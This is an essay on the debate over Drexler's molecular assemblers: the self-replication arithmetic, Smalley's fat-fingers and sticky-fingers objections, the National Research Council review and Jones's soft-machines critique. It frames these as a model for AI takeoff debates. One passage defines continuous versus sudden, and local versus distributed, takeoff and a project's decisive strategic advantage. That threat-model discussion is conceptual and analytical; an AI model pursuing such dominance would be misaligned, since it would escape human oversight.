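# Objections to a Sudden Assembler Breakthrough and Later Arguments for a Gradual AI Takeoff

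## What a sudden assembler breakthrough was supposed to be

An assembler is a proposed molecular machine, not yet built, that would position reactive molecules to build structures to atomic specification, including copies of itself. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced the idea to a wide public in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and gave a narrower, more technical account in *Nanosystems* (1992). Some futurists came to expect a single breakthrough, after which the group with the first working assembler could, within days or months, outproduce the rest of the world and outgun it if it chose. Chemists and physicists disputed whether such a machine was possible or near, and economists disputed whether it would change things suddenly or leave one group in control. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had much the same dispute about artificial intelligence,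 with nanotechnology as one of their cases.

By 2004, according to The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, the word "nanotechnology" had come to mean two things. Some people used it for a new branch of materials science, whose products included sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers. Others used it for Drexler's far larger programme, which he later called molecular manufacturing. The dispute over a sudden breakthrough concerns only molecular manufacturing.

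### The replicator in the bottle

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints the passage of *Engines of Creation* that made the idea famous. Drexler imagines a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a device reads a tape whose bumps control when the arm moves and when it changes tools. Conveyors bring in molecules, and the arm presses each one into place, where it bonds on contact. Mechanosynthesis refers to this use of a mechanical device to bring molecules together at a chosen site, whereas chemists ordinarily let them meet at random in a liquid.

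Drexler expected people to build the assembler in stages. Genetic engineers would first learn to make new proteins. Well-designed proteins would assemble themselves into larger devices under Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a liquid. Some of those devices would be programmable, and people would use them to build better ones until one could copy itself.

Drexler assumed that an assembler arm could handle a million atoms a second, based on two comparisons. Fast enzymes already process almost a million molecules a second, and an arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm can swing back and forth about fifty million times as fast, so a million movements a second would be slow for it. He estimated that a replicator with several arms, tape readers, chemical processors and a simple computer would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, and raised this to a billion to leave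 a margin. He also assumed that the whole machine would work only as fast as a single arm. At that rate, it would make a complete copy of itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under seventeen minutes, about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions.

If each copy also makes copies, one machine becomes 2^(t/T) machines after a time t, where T is the time a machine takes to copy itself. With a T of 1,000 seconds, the number of machines doubles 36 times in ten hours, reaching 2^36, or about 69 billion. If only the first machine did any building, it would make 36 copies in that time.

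Sixty-nine billion machines weigh only one to two milligrams altogether if their atoms are mostly carbon. The next thirty doublings matter more because they bring the mass past a ton in a little over eight hours. This is consistent with Drexler's remark that the copies would weigh a ton in less than a day.

The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out nearly all the engineering constraints, including the bottle's limited feedstock, waste heat and copying errors. Drexler knew this, and wrote that assemblers would need materials, energy and instructions from outside. The example gives an upper limit on growth when supply is not a constraint. It does not predict growth in a real bottle, let alone a real economy.

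### From the bottle to the desktop

A single replicator would be far too slow to make a chair. An arm that places a million carbon atoms a second, one at a time, would need more than a trillion years to make a kilogram of diamond. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that studied the consequences of Drexler's proposal, wrote in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) that a single nanoscale fabricator cannot build large products, and proposed a factory that holds a great many of them.

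Drexler had already moved that way by 1992. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, the capabilities he claimed in *Nanosystems* included assembling one-kilogram objects in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours) and production systems that could double their capital stock in about the same time. If each arm places a million atoms per second, assembling a kilogram of carbon in 10,000 seconds takes about five million billion arms working at once.

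The factory uses what Drexler calls convergent assembly. Molecular devices make tiny blocks, larger devices join the blocks into bigger ones, and so on up to the finished product. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, Drexler explains that if each piece consists of a thousand smaller pieces, ten levels of assembly separate a car from its molecules. Ten levels allow for 10^30 of the smallest pieces, which is more than the number of atoms in a car. The products would be mostly diamondoid, a stiff, diamond-like carbon material.

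This was only a partial break with the earlier picture. Freitas and Merkle note that *Nanosystems* also describes a small floating assembler with about a hundred moving parts and some twenty million atoms. They trace the phrase "universal assembler", which did Drexler a good deal of harm, to a section heading in *Engines of Creation*, though Drexler wrote in the text that assemblers would not be able to build everything that could exist. The chemist Richard Smalley later objected that an assembler would need impossible "fingers", and that dispute was partly about which of these machines Drexler was defending.

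By 2015 Drexler was describing factories, desktop-sized or larger, that would take in simple molecules of common elements and put out objects defined by data files. Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), give his reasoning about speed. Parts spaced a nanometre apart on a conveyor moving at ten centimetres a second allow 100 million reactions a second. Even at a hundredth of that rate, a cautious assumption, a factory a metre across could make the parts for a second factory in about 1,000 seconds, given enough energy and cooling.

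So the figure from 1986 was used again, this time for a machine the size of a workbench. Drexler insists that "grey goo", the scenario in which free-living replicators eat the biosphere, has nothing to do with factories of this kind, and he has a point. But then objections to grey goo don't rule out a sudden breakthrough, because it requires only fast self-copying, which the factory can do.

### The argument, premise by premise

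To conclude that some group will soon gain overwhelming power in a matter of days or months, one needs all of the following:

- Assemblers are possible.
- People can reach them soon.
- The first working one changes output abruptly.
- Its owner needs no trading partners, a condition that economists call autarky.
- The owner's lead, the time by which it is ahead of the next group, is long compared with the self-reproduction time.

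The case for an abrupt change is that a replicator would double far faster than the world economy, which takes something like twenty years. The replicator in the bottle takes seventeen minutes, but even a much slower machine would cause an abrupt change. In *First-Stage Nanoproducts and Nanoweaponry*, the futurist Anissimov took Phoenix's design, with a ten-kilogram factory that needs fifteen hours to duplicate itself, and calculated that one factory could become 200 million, enough for most households in a large country, in under 28 doublings, or about eighteen days. He conceded that early factories might need a lot of power and feedstock, which would slow growth. He also expected that by 2020 people would know enough to build such a factory, which did not happen.

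The owner of a factory that runs on carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon, and that also makes the parts for the next factory, would be nearly self-sufficient. Drexler suggested in 2015 that people in places without industrial infrastructure could supply such factories with materials from their surroundings. The factory would still need energy, perhaps five or ten times the thermodynamic minimum, and designs. Designs are the weak point in this self-sufficiency, because the factory's value depends on which data files its owner has.

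The argument that a new technology would create a new master depends mostly on the premise about the lead. If the first group is ten days ahead and its factories copy themselves in fifteen hours, it can have 65,536 factories by the time its rival switches on one. If copying takes a year, the same lead gives it only about two per cent more factories than its rival. Hanson later put this relation between lead and copying time into a formula.

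Drexler took the danger seriously. In the book *Nano* (1995), the science writer Ed Regis reports Drexler's reasoning that the first nation with the technology would become the world's dominant power, so it had better be a democracy. Regis adds that the work needs no Manhattan Project and that someone could conceivably do it in a garage. That is in tension with the first claim, because rivals could work in garages too, which makes a long lead harder to expect. A scenario in the Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter from Drexler's second book, *Unbounding the Future*, looks more like an ordinary technological race, with Japan ahead, Europe behind it, and the United States starting late but gaining speed through its resources and software.

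Drexler's own account also weakens the premise of a sudden breakthrough. In the 2015 conversation, he described continuous advances from soft devices that assemble themselves in solution to hard, dry factories, with useful products along the way. Of the five people Open Philanthropy interviewed for its study, Drexler and Phoenix had the shortest timelines. But the interviewees thought it extremely unlikely that a sudden increase in dangerous capability would surprise a close observer of the field, unless someone ran a secret crash programme, and they disagreed about how plausible that was. These are a few people's opinions about a machine that does not exist, so they should not count for much, but even the technology's best-known advocates did not expect it to arrive without warning.

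### Four questions

People who argued about assemblers often mixed up four questions. The first is whether assemblers are possible, and the second is whether they are near. The third is whether the change would be sudden, with the first working machine abruptly changing output. The fourth is whether power would be concentrated, with one group holding it alone. Autarky and a long lead both belong to the fourth question.

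Charles Babbage's mechanical computer shows that answering yes to one of these questions does little to settle the others. His nineteenth-century design was sound in principle, but the Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, another chapter of the same book, points out that it needed precisely machined parts that manufacturers of his day could not supply. A working computer was therefore possible but not near. When working computers arrived, around the 1940s, groups in Germany, Britain and the United States built them within a few years of one another, and businesses then took decades to reorganise around them. Proving in 1840 that a general-purpose computer could exist would not have shown when one would be built, whether several groups would succeed at about the same time, or how quickly businesses would adapt.

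Drexler saw the difference between the first two questions clearly. In 1992 he testified on molecular manufacturing before the Senate Subcommittee on Science, Technology, and Space, according to the encyclopedia entry *Kim Eric Drexler*. Regis reports that Senator Al Gore asked him how far out the technology was, and what advances to expect by 2010 if it got the kind of support that biotechnology had received. Drexler replied that this was one of the hardest questions in the area. He knew how to calculate the behaviour of molecular machinery, but not the rate of progress of a research programme with a series of challenges to overcome. He still offered an estimate, saying that "fifteen years would not be surprising for major, large-scale applications."

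Drexler called his method exploratory engineering and described it, in words that Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler*, as a study of "the timeless implications of known physical law". It could address what was physically possible, but not when anyone would build it. Fifteen years from the hearing was 2007. In 2015 Drexler did not expect desktop factories within the next ten years, though he thought a well-organised and properly focused effort might manage it. Hanson accepts that physical law allows this kind of manufacturing but faults Drexler's reasoning about society, and suddenness and concentration are social questions.

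Several of the scientists whom Regis quotes were also less hostile to the physics than their tone suggests. George Whitesides, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, answered "Maybe" to the question of whether the devices would work if someone could build them. He complained that "assembler" merely names something nobody knows how to do. The physicist Sheldon Glashow thought the only kooky part of the scheme was the premise that one can actually make the things. Neither man offered a proof that assemblers were impossible. Both objected that Drexler had skipped the hard part, which mostly disputes the claim that assemblers were near.

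In the debate about AI, takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. In a continuous takeoff, each level of ability comes after a slightly lower one that already has large effects. The opposite is a discontinuity, a jump in some measure of progress equal to many years of advance at the earlier rate. A continuous takeoff can still be fast, as the replicator in the bottle illustrates. Once the first machine exists, the number of machines grows along a smooth curve, however fast. The jump comes at the start, if people go straight from an economy that doubles in decades to a machine that copies itself in minutes. If they had first built machines that copied themselves in a year, then in a month, then in a day, and put each to use, they would have reached the same speed without a discontinuity.

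A takeoff is local if one project outgrows the rest of the world, and distributed if progress is spread across many firms and countries that trade with and copy one another. A project has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is large enough to dominate all its rivals. Either kind of takeoff could be gradual or sudden. For example, a leader that keeps its discoveries secret might pull away through many small steps, while a sudden discovery might leak to everybody within a week.

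## The exchange between Drexler and Smalley on whether assemblers are possible

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, was the best-known scientist to argue that assemblers are impossible. He had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He was also a leading advocate of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which has coordinated US government nanoscale research since 2000. He and Drexler argued in public from 2001 to 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presented their last exchange, four letters in the magazine Chemical & Engineering News.

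In one of those letters, Smalley told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had led him into nanotechnology. He later became a public critic, apparently partly because of the chemistry and partly because of a scare.

### Joy's essay

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in the Wired magazine article *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that self-copying machines might destroy the biosphere. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years.

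Joy's grounds for that date were weak. Physicists had earlier persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. He changed his mind in 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, had become practical. But progress on molecules that switch a current is poor evidence about when machines that build molecules will arrive. Joy also expected the danger to come from wide access, because he feared that individuals and small groups would need only knowledge, without rare materials or large facilities. That is close to the opposite of one group holding the technology alone.

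According to Baum, Smalley believed that such talk threatened public support for nanotechnology. In a federal report on the field's effects on society, he called self-replicating nanorobots "an impossible, childish fantasy". Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots* relayed the remark to Drexler's supporters. The institute, which Drexler had co-founded, later argued in *Is the Revolution Real?* that fear for government funding explained the whole attack. That fear may explain the timing, but it has no bearing on whether Smalley's chemistry was right. Drexler also had an interest in the budget, since he wanted some of it for molecular manufacturing.

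### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley made his case in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001. His "simple answer" to how soon the world would see Drexler's robots was "never." Finney (2001) copied out the central passages in a mailing-list message headed *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*.

Smalley first supposed, for the sake of argument, that an assembler might place up to a billion atoms a second. Working alone, it would need millions of years to make a mole of material (about twelve grams, if the material is carbon). If it could copy itself, though, there would be enough assemblers within a minute to make a mole in a fraction of a millisecond.

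Drexler had assumed a million atoms a second, a thousandth of Smalley's figure. A machine of a billion atoms would copy itself in one second at Smalley's rate and in 1,000 seconds at Drexler's, so sixty doublings would take a minute at the first rate and almost seventeen hours at the second. Drexler and his colleagues replied that diamondoid machines running at Smalley's rate would overheat and fall apart in milliseconds. They were right to correct the rate, but the correction doesn't answer Smalley's main argument that no such machine could work at any speed.

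Smalley's argument starts from how molecules react. Chemical bonds consist of shared electrons, and how strongly two atoms bond depends on the position and identity of all the other atoms nearby, which shift when a new atom arrives. Smalley estimated that an ordinary reaction involves between five and fifteen atoms in a space about a nanometre on each side. To be sure of the result, he argued, an assembler would have to control every one of them, with a separate manipulator for each. But manipulators are also made of atoms, and even a narrow tip is several atoms wide, so a dozen of them would not fit around one reaction. He called this the fat fingers problem.

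The sticky fingers problem is the difficulty of releasing an atom. A tool holds a reactive atom by bonding to it, so to leave the atom in place, the tool must break that bond without pulling the atom back off the workpiece or disturbing its neighbours. Smalley thought this would often be impossible, and he described both the sticky fingers and fat fingers problems as fundamental.

Later in 2001 Drexler and seven colleagues answered in *A Debate About Assemblers*. Two of the seven, Freitas and Merkle, gave a fuller answer in 2004. They pointed out that many reactions involve only two reactants. An assembler can fix one to a surface and bring the other to it on a single tip, which experimenters had already done with a scanning tunnelling microscope. If that still left too little room, ordinary chemistry could supply parts of ten to a hundred atoms, and the assembler would only have to join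 the parts.

In this reply, Freitas and Merkle counted reactants, but Smalley had counted atoms, and two molecules can easily contain fifteen atoms between them. Drexler gave the better answer in 2003, when he wrote that the atoms in a reacting molecule stay bonded to their neighbours and so need no fingers of their own. If a tool holds a molecule at one end, the molecule's own bonds hold the rest of it in shape. Drexler thus used the stickiness of atoms, which Smalley had raised as an objection, to explain why a single tool might be enough.

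Freitas and Merkle answered the objection about letting go by arguing that even if some reactions are unworkable, a great many others could still work. Their main example was the ribosome, which joins amino acids into proteins in living cells, following the order in a genetic message. It handles whole molecules, puts each in the right place and releases the finished chain. If fat and sticky fingers were fundamental obstacles to building molecules by position, ribosomes could not work either.

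Drexler's side also had a worked example of how a tool could release an atom. In 1998, Stephen Walch and Merkle calculated a reaction in which a tool holds a carbon atom by a double bond and presses it against a diamond surface, where the atom bonds. Twisting the tool ninety degrees breaks one half of the double bond, which depends on the alignment of the bond's two ends. Pulling the tool away then breaks the other half and leaves the carbon on the surface. The calculation covered only one reaction, but it shows that researchers had thought about how to release an atom, contrary to the claim that nobody had.

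### The open letters

In April 2003 Drexler published an open letter accusing Smalley of misrepresenting his work, and the Foresight Institute sent copies to several dozen researchers, officials and journalists. Drexler wrote that since 1981 he had proposed positioning reactive molecules mechanically, never manipulating individual atoms. He said that what he called "Smalley fingers" solved no problem and appeared in no design. He asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing, and wrote again in July because he had received no answer.

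The charge of misrepresentation against Smalley is fair if it concerns Drexler's technical papers. But many people held the atom-by-atom idea that Smalley attacked, and some of them had taken it from Drexler's own popular book. The New Atlantis found the White House website describing manufacture "on an atom-by-atom basis", and Drexler himself had measured his assembler's speed in atoms per second.

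Drexler ended the April letter with a remark Smalley had made to a journalist in 2000. Smalley had said that when scientists call something possible, they probably underestimate how long it will take, but when they call it impossible, they are probably wrong. Smalley would have had a much stronger case if he had argued only that Drexler was underestimating how long assemblers would take.

### Water, or a new chemistry

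Smalley's reply, which Chemical & Engineering News printed on 1 December 2003, began with an apology for any offence. He then took Drexler's denial as a concession. He argued that if fingers cannot place single atoms, they cannot place larger building blocks either, because a block has even more atoms to control. He asked what the assembler would use instead.

Smalley based his reply on a sentence in Drexler's open letter, which said that assemblers, "like enzymes and ribosomes", neither have nor need Smalley fingers. Drexler meant only that all three do without them. Smalley took him to mean that assemblers would work as enzymes do, and used that reading to pose a dilemma.

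Smalley agreed that an assembler could do precise chemistry if its tools were enzymes or something similar. But he held that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so they cannot build anything that water would destroy. Living things make a vast range of materials, but none makes silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. A machine with the same chemistry could not make a radio or a laser. It would also need a supply of fresh enzymes and a way to choose the right one and detect when it was damaged.

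If the tools instead worked without water, Drexler would need them to be as selective as enzymes, which depend heavily on water to fold into shape and steer their reactions. Smalley called this waterless chemistry a vast area that "has eluded us for centuries" and asked Drexler to describe it.

Drexler took the second option and denied that it was so mysterious. In his factories, conveyors would carry molecules and positioning devices would bring them together under computer control, without enzymes, living cells or swarms of nanobots. He called this mechanosynthesis or machine-phase chemistry. In a liquid, chemists have to rely on differences in reactivity to favour the right reaction, but in Drexler's scheme a molecule would meet only the partner that the machine presents to it, which should prevent most side reactions. Chemical groups fixed near the reaction site could do some of what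 water does around an enzyme.

Drexler also claimed that the device would speed up reactions by holding two molecules in the best alignment while they vibrated against each other more than a trillion times a second. If each step lasted a microsecond, the molecules would have over a million chances to react. He concluded that, for suitably chosen reactants, machines could carry out millions of steps a second, as reliably as a computer switches its circuits. He answered Smalley's questions about damage and error by proposing spare capacity, so that the factory would keep working when parts failed.

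Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that Drexler had left the room where they were discussing real chemistry and gone back to his "mechanical world". He argued that pushing two molecules together will certainly cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. A reaction follows a path through a space of many dimensions, he said, and a robot arm controls only a few of them.

A rigid tool can move in three directions and turn about three axes, so its operator controls six quantities, while ten reacting atoms have thirty coordinates between them. Bonds and surroundings determine the rest, as Drexler had said, but they move the atoms to wherever the energy is lowest, which may not give the desired product. Drexler had accepted that some conditions would yield the wrong product, and that the designer would then have to change the conditions or the target. Smalley answered that he had never seen a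 convincing argument that the list of conditions and targets that work reliably would be anything but "a very, very short list".

The two men had now arrived at the question of how many reactions work reliably when a machine positions the molecules, and whether those reactions are enough to build another such machine. Experiments could settle this, but neither letter gives an estimate.

### What each side established

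Smalley showed that an assembler cannot steer every atom in a reaction separately, and that positioning two molecules does not guarantee the right product. Because of the second point, Drexler has to identify reactions that work, but Smalley did not show that no set of reactions could do so. Freitas and Merkle wrote that a proof of impossibility has to cover every possible design, while one feasible design is enough to prove feasibility. Smalley took Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as an implicit admission that the idea could not work, which doesn't follow.

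His claim about enzymes was also wrong as he stated it. The Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* cited a 1984 report by A. Zaks and A. M. Klibanov that many enzymes still function in organic solvents without water. Some even act on vapours. This finding weakens one side of the dilemma but does not remove it, because cells had made those enzymes in water, and an enzyme in a dry solvent still does not make steel.

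The suggestion that dry chemistry had eluded people for centuries was a weakness in Smalley's argument, and he was well placed to notice it. Industry makes silicon and steel without water, and fullerenes form in hot carbon vapour. Drexler mentioned chemical vapour deposition, which produces diamond from gas. But nobody had shown, on any useful scale, dry chemistry that repeatedly puts a chosen molecule at a chosen site.

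An assembler might need only a few kinds of reaction. The ribosome makes every protein in the body by forming one kind of bond between about twenty kinds of amino acid. If a dozen dry reactions could build stiff carbon structures, including the machine's own tools, the machine could in principle copy itself even if it couldn't make most other things. Smalley's objection is therefore stronger against a machine that builds almost anything than against one that copies itself, and copying matters more for a sudden breakthrough.

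Drexler showed that his design did not depend on the fingers that Smalley had ridiculed, and that living cells already build molecules by position. He did not show that his factories would reach the error rates and speeds he gave for them. He wrote that his analysis had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny", but that is weak evidence if few critics had scrutinised it. The Foresight Institute itself complained that sceptics usually ignored the technical literature. More detailed criticism came from physicists who studied surfaces and thermal noise, and from people who had tried positional chemistry in the laboratory.

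### Possible, but how soon?

Smalley accepted that a working replicator would multiply explosively, but he argued that one could not exist. If he was right, there would be no assembler breakthrough, sudden or gradual. But almost nothing in his argument concerned speed, so anyone who rejected his chemistry could still expect an overnight transformation.

Drexler's letters unintentionally did more to weaken that scenario. He wrote that building nanofactories would take a "multistage systems engineering effort". The route was much the same as in *Engines of Creation*, from self-assembled machines in solution to machines with ever greater control over where reactions occur. He added that uncoordinated science projects would never produce nanofactories. Such a programme has many visible steps and needs chemists and engineers from several fields, so rivals would have time to notice it and start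 their own. The last stage might still come quickly, since a factory that can build another factory needs no further invention to multiply.

In the same letter he warned that "in a competitive world" a failure to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to unilateral disarmament. He assumed that the technology would give its owner an enormous advantage over anyone who lacked it, and that somebody else would build it if the United States did not. If the second assumption is right, a race is more likely than a lasting monopoly, unless one competitor has a long lead.

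Freitas and Merkle predicted that the first molecular assembler or nanofactory would appear between 2015 and 2019. The first simple mechanical replicator, which a person had to operate by hand, appeared in 1957, and the first automatic one in 2002. They added that forty-five-year interval to 1970 and 1974, when biologists had put together a living amoeba from parts of other amoebas. The forecast, which extrapolated from a single interval between two toys, failed. Freitas and Merkle thought the schedule depended more on budgets than on technical difficulty.

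### The review Drexler asked for

While Drexler and Smalley were exchanging letters, Congress was writing a nanotechnology bill. The House version called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, but the final version replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules in a liquid settle into ordered structures without a machine to place them. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association, admitted to a reporter that the group had approached Senator John McCain's staff to get the original study removed. The New Atlantis objected that the new wording made the study useless, because chemists had already achieved molecular self-assembly.

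The act is dated 3 December 2003, two days after the letters appeared, so the printed exchange can hardly have caused the change. Congress had dropped the question of whether anyone could build self-replicating nanoscale machines, but another clause of the act ordered a study of responsible development that was to cover such machines and their release into nature. The National Research Council's *Statement of Task* reproduces this clause.

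The National Research Council, through which the US National Academies advise the government, addressed the dropped question anyway. Its committee held a workshop in February 2005 and chose to consider manufacturing systems that could build complex objects with molecular precision. Opinions on timing varied widely. At a National Academies meeting on the subject, the communication scholar David Berube said molecular manufacturing was at least fifty years away, according to Foresight Institute's *National Academy meeting on molecular manufacturing, part 2*.

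In a chapter of the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), the committee found self-assembly adequate for materials and simple devices, but not for very complex objects, because plain self-assembly cannot correct errors. If each join fails one time in a million, an object with a million joins comes out perfect about 37 per cent of the time, and one with ten million joins about once in 22,000 attempts. The committee noted that manufacturers can reduce such errors by restricting how the parts move or by removing bad parts between stages. Drexler had proposed restricting the parts' movement with conveyors and positioning devices.

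The committee wrote that the technical arguments about molecular manufacturing "make use of accepted scientific knowledge", and it named no physical law that they broke. But it found the feasibility of the technology difficult to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas by experiment. The machines would need very low error rates, very high speed and near-perfect thermodynamic efficiency to make large objects, and the committee called the step from laboratory demonstrations to such systems a daunting task.

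According to its conclusion, the range of reactions such systems could eventually carry out and their error rates, speed and energy efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". Theorists could calculate how perfect and complex the products might be, but they could not make confident predictions about either. Nor could anyone predict the best research path to systems that greatly outperform biology.

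The first item on that list is the same as Smalley's short list, but the committee did not agree with him that it must be short. The third item is the speed that Drexler's seventeen-minute copying time depends on, and the committee did not accept that either. The finding rules out confidence that assemblers will never be built, and also confidence that the first working one would transform the economy within days.

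The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket. Drexler had similarly likened it to studies of spaceflight before Sputnik in his open letter. The comparison with Tsiolkovsky is flattering, since he was right, but the first satellite came fifty-four years after his paper. The committee also compared Drexler's work to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

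Drexler welcomed the report in *Molecular Manufacturing* (2010), an essay on his blog, calling it the most credible study of the subject to date. He admitted that its tone was sceptical, but argued that the committee had presented its doubts as a matter of work not yet done and had found no errors in his analysis. He also wrote that it had called for research aimed explicitly at developing the technology.

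The first part of this reading is accurate, but the last part goes further than the text. The committee wrote that the most appropriate funding would depend on whether investigators could produce experimental demonstrations that link to abstract models. It also suggested defining some basic experimental steps and proof-of-principle studies. The committee therefore supported experiments, conditional on results, but not the coordinated engineering programme that Drexler wanted. The report's summary contains formal recommendations on matters such as expert advice, education and safety research, but none on molecular manufacturing. Drexler's long quotation from the chapter also stops just before a sentence less favourable to his case, in which the committee observes that showing a structure would be stable "does not tell one how to build it" and that the arguments did not yet amount to a research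 plan.

### Where the money went

The programme that Smalley had wanted to protect was well funded. Eleven federal agencies reported spending about $1.1 billion on nanotechnology in the 2005 fiscal year. Congress appropriated about $21.8 billion for it from 2000 through the 2016 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology*.

Molecular manufacturing received almost no funding under its own name. The Foresight Institute reported that it got no direct federal funding and that none of the about two dozen talks at the initiative's 2003 conference covered it. The institute was hardly neutral, but The New Atlantis also found that virtually all the money had gone to more mundane research. A blogger had already concluded in *Clash of nanotech titans* (December 2003) that Smalley had won "in the public arena". Drexler wrote in 2010 that he had seen no substantive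 federal response to the committee's findings. One advisory document did quote them, but in an edited form that made them appear to concern self-assembly.

It is hard to know how much of this Smalley caused. The trade association had its own reasons to avoid an idea that frightened people, and the committee found that molecular manufacturing lay outside the mainstream of science and engineering. Some of the work that was funded still helped Drexler's programme. In his 2010 essay he pointed to rapid progress in protein engineering and in structures made of folded DNA, funded chiefly by programmes in biology and medicine. He considered these the early stages of the route he had described to Smalley. But no government paid for the coordinated effort he thought necessary, so the absence of an assembler today is only weak evidence that Smalley was right about the chemistry.

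## Richard Jones's case for soft machines and a long road

Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield who studied polymers and other soft materials, accepted much more of Drexler's argument than Smalley did, but he still expected molecular manufacturing to take far longer than its supporters believed. He published the book *Soft Machines* in 2004 and argued with Drexler's supporters for years on a blog of the same name.

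Jones set out his position at the end of 2004 in the Soft Machines post *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*. Nanoscale machines are possible, because living cells are full of them, and he credited Drexler with pointing this out in *Engines of Creation*. He found no obvious errors that would quickly invalidate *Nanosystems*, and no obvious violations of physical law in its proposals. But later research had overtaken some of Drexler's estimates, and many vital parts were still "black boxes", with a function but no worked-out design. He concluded that diamondoid machinery would be "very much more difficult to implement than its proponents think".

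Jones cautiously accepted that assemblers are possible but firmly rejected the idea that they are near. He also doubted that they would be worth the trouble. Other technologies would have decades to improve before anyone could build diamondoid machines, and he expected nanotechnology to have its largest effects in computing, energy and medicine, where diamond's strength would matter little. This argument is weaker, because a factory that could copy itself in a day would be valuable even if it made only structural goods.

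An editor once credited him with a stronger view than he held. In June 2008 the contents page of the magazine IEEE Spectrum announced that tiny repair robots violate the laws of physics. The article it advertised was Jones's *Rupturing the nanotech rapture*, in which he made no such claim, as the Foresight Institute noted in *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?*

### Why a submarine does not scale down

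Popular pictures of nanotechnology often show a tiny submarine in the bloodstream. Jones used the submarine in his Physics World article *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) to explain how physics changes with size.

A ship keeps moving after its engines stop because it has inertia. The Reynolds number compares inertia with viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flow, and it falls as objects get smaller and slower. At the nanoscale, inertia has almost no effect. The physicist Edward Purcell calculated that even a bacterium, which is far larger than a nanoscale machine, coasts for less than the width of an atom when it stops swimming.

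The submarine would also be subject to Brownian motion, with water molecules striking it from every side, pushing it off course and bending its parts. In *Challenges in Soft Nanotechnology* (2009), Jones wrote that particles that propel themselves with a chemical reaction travel in a straight line only until random collisions turn them, and then wander. The time a particle holds its course is proportional to the cube of its radius, so a particle a tenth the size loses its direction in a thousandth of the time.

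Finally, small objects have a lot of surface for their volume, so the forces between surfaces are very strong. Jones thought the submarine would probably stick to the first thing it touched.

Cells depend on the conditions that would wreck the submarine. Brownian motion carries molecules around a cell without conveyors and brings them together in one orientation after another. When two matching patches meet, surface forces hold them together. In this process, called self-assembly, the shapes and chemistry of the molecules determine the finished structure. Cells also make use of flexibility. Unlike a rigid part, a protein can change shape when a smaller molecule binds to it. Muscle proteins turn such changes into movement, and other proteins use them to switch a reaction on or off.

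Soft nanotechnology builds devices on these principles. Its best-known success is the delivery system in the covid vaccines from Moderna and BioNTech. These vaccines carry messenger RNA, a strand of instructions for making a protein. The strand is fragile and needs help to get into a cell. Fatty molecules called lipids assemble around the RNA into a particle roughly a hundred nanometres across. A cell engulfs the particle in a small compartment, which then turns acidic. Some of the lipids gain a positive charge in the acid and disrupt the compartment's membrane, which lets the RNA out.

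In *The slow road to digital matter*, a Soft Machines post written in the first half of 2026, Jones traced this system to research on carrying chemotherapy drugs to tumours. His 2004 article had already described a company that wrapped drug molecules in lipid shells. The vaccines therefore show that soft nanotechnology can reach mass production after a long series of useful steps. They are much weaker evidence about diamondoid machines, on which nobody has spent comparable effort.

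Soft nanotechnology has not offered another route to a sudden breakthrough. The lipid particles cannot copy themselves. In 2009 Jones wrote that the mechanisms living things use to reproduce seemed "quite out of reach to any synthetic system". He also expected that designers of complex soft devices would have to use something like evolution to find good designs.

Drexler's supporters complained that critics who ridiculed swimming robots were attacking designs he had long abandoned. *No gooey nonsense* (2008), apparently Drexler's own reader comment on a different article, called his early ideas "thoroughly obsolete" by the time of *Nanosystems* and said nothing in the later designs resembled a "nanobug".

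This complaint is partly valid against Jones's submarine. Parts in a dry, sealed factory would face neither viscosity nor collisions with water molecules, and a sudden breakthrough requires only the factory. In 2008 Jones wrote that if rigid machines could work only in a vacuum at low temperatures, their economic importance "would be virtually nil". That doesn't follow, because chipmakers already carry out many steps in a vacuum, and diamond parts made in a cold chamber would still be useful outside it.

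But the submarine was a fair target, because the futurist Ray Kurzweil was still predicting robots in the bloodstream in 2005, and they were central to his hopes for medicine. Jones also knew about the factory. His most detailed objections were about its parts, which would still vibrate with heat and have surfaces that attract each other, even in a perfect vacuum.

### Six challenges

Jones published those objections in December 2005, after a public debate in Nottingham, in the Soft Machines post *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. He attached a piece of research to each one. In the comments, he compared the list to a referee's report on a $50 million proposal. He said he would recommend rejecting the proposal, but awarding $2 million for preliminary studies and asking the applicants to come back in two years.

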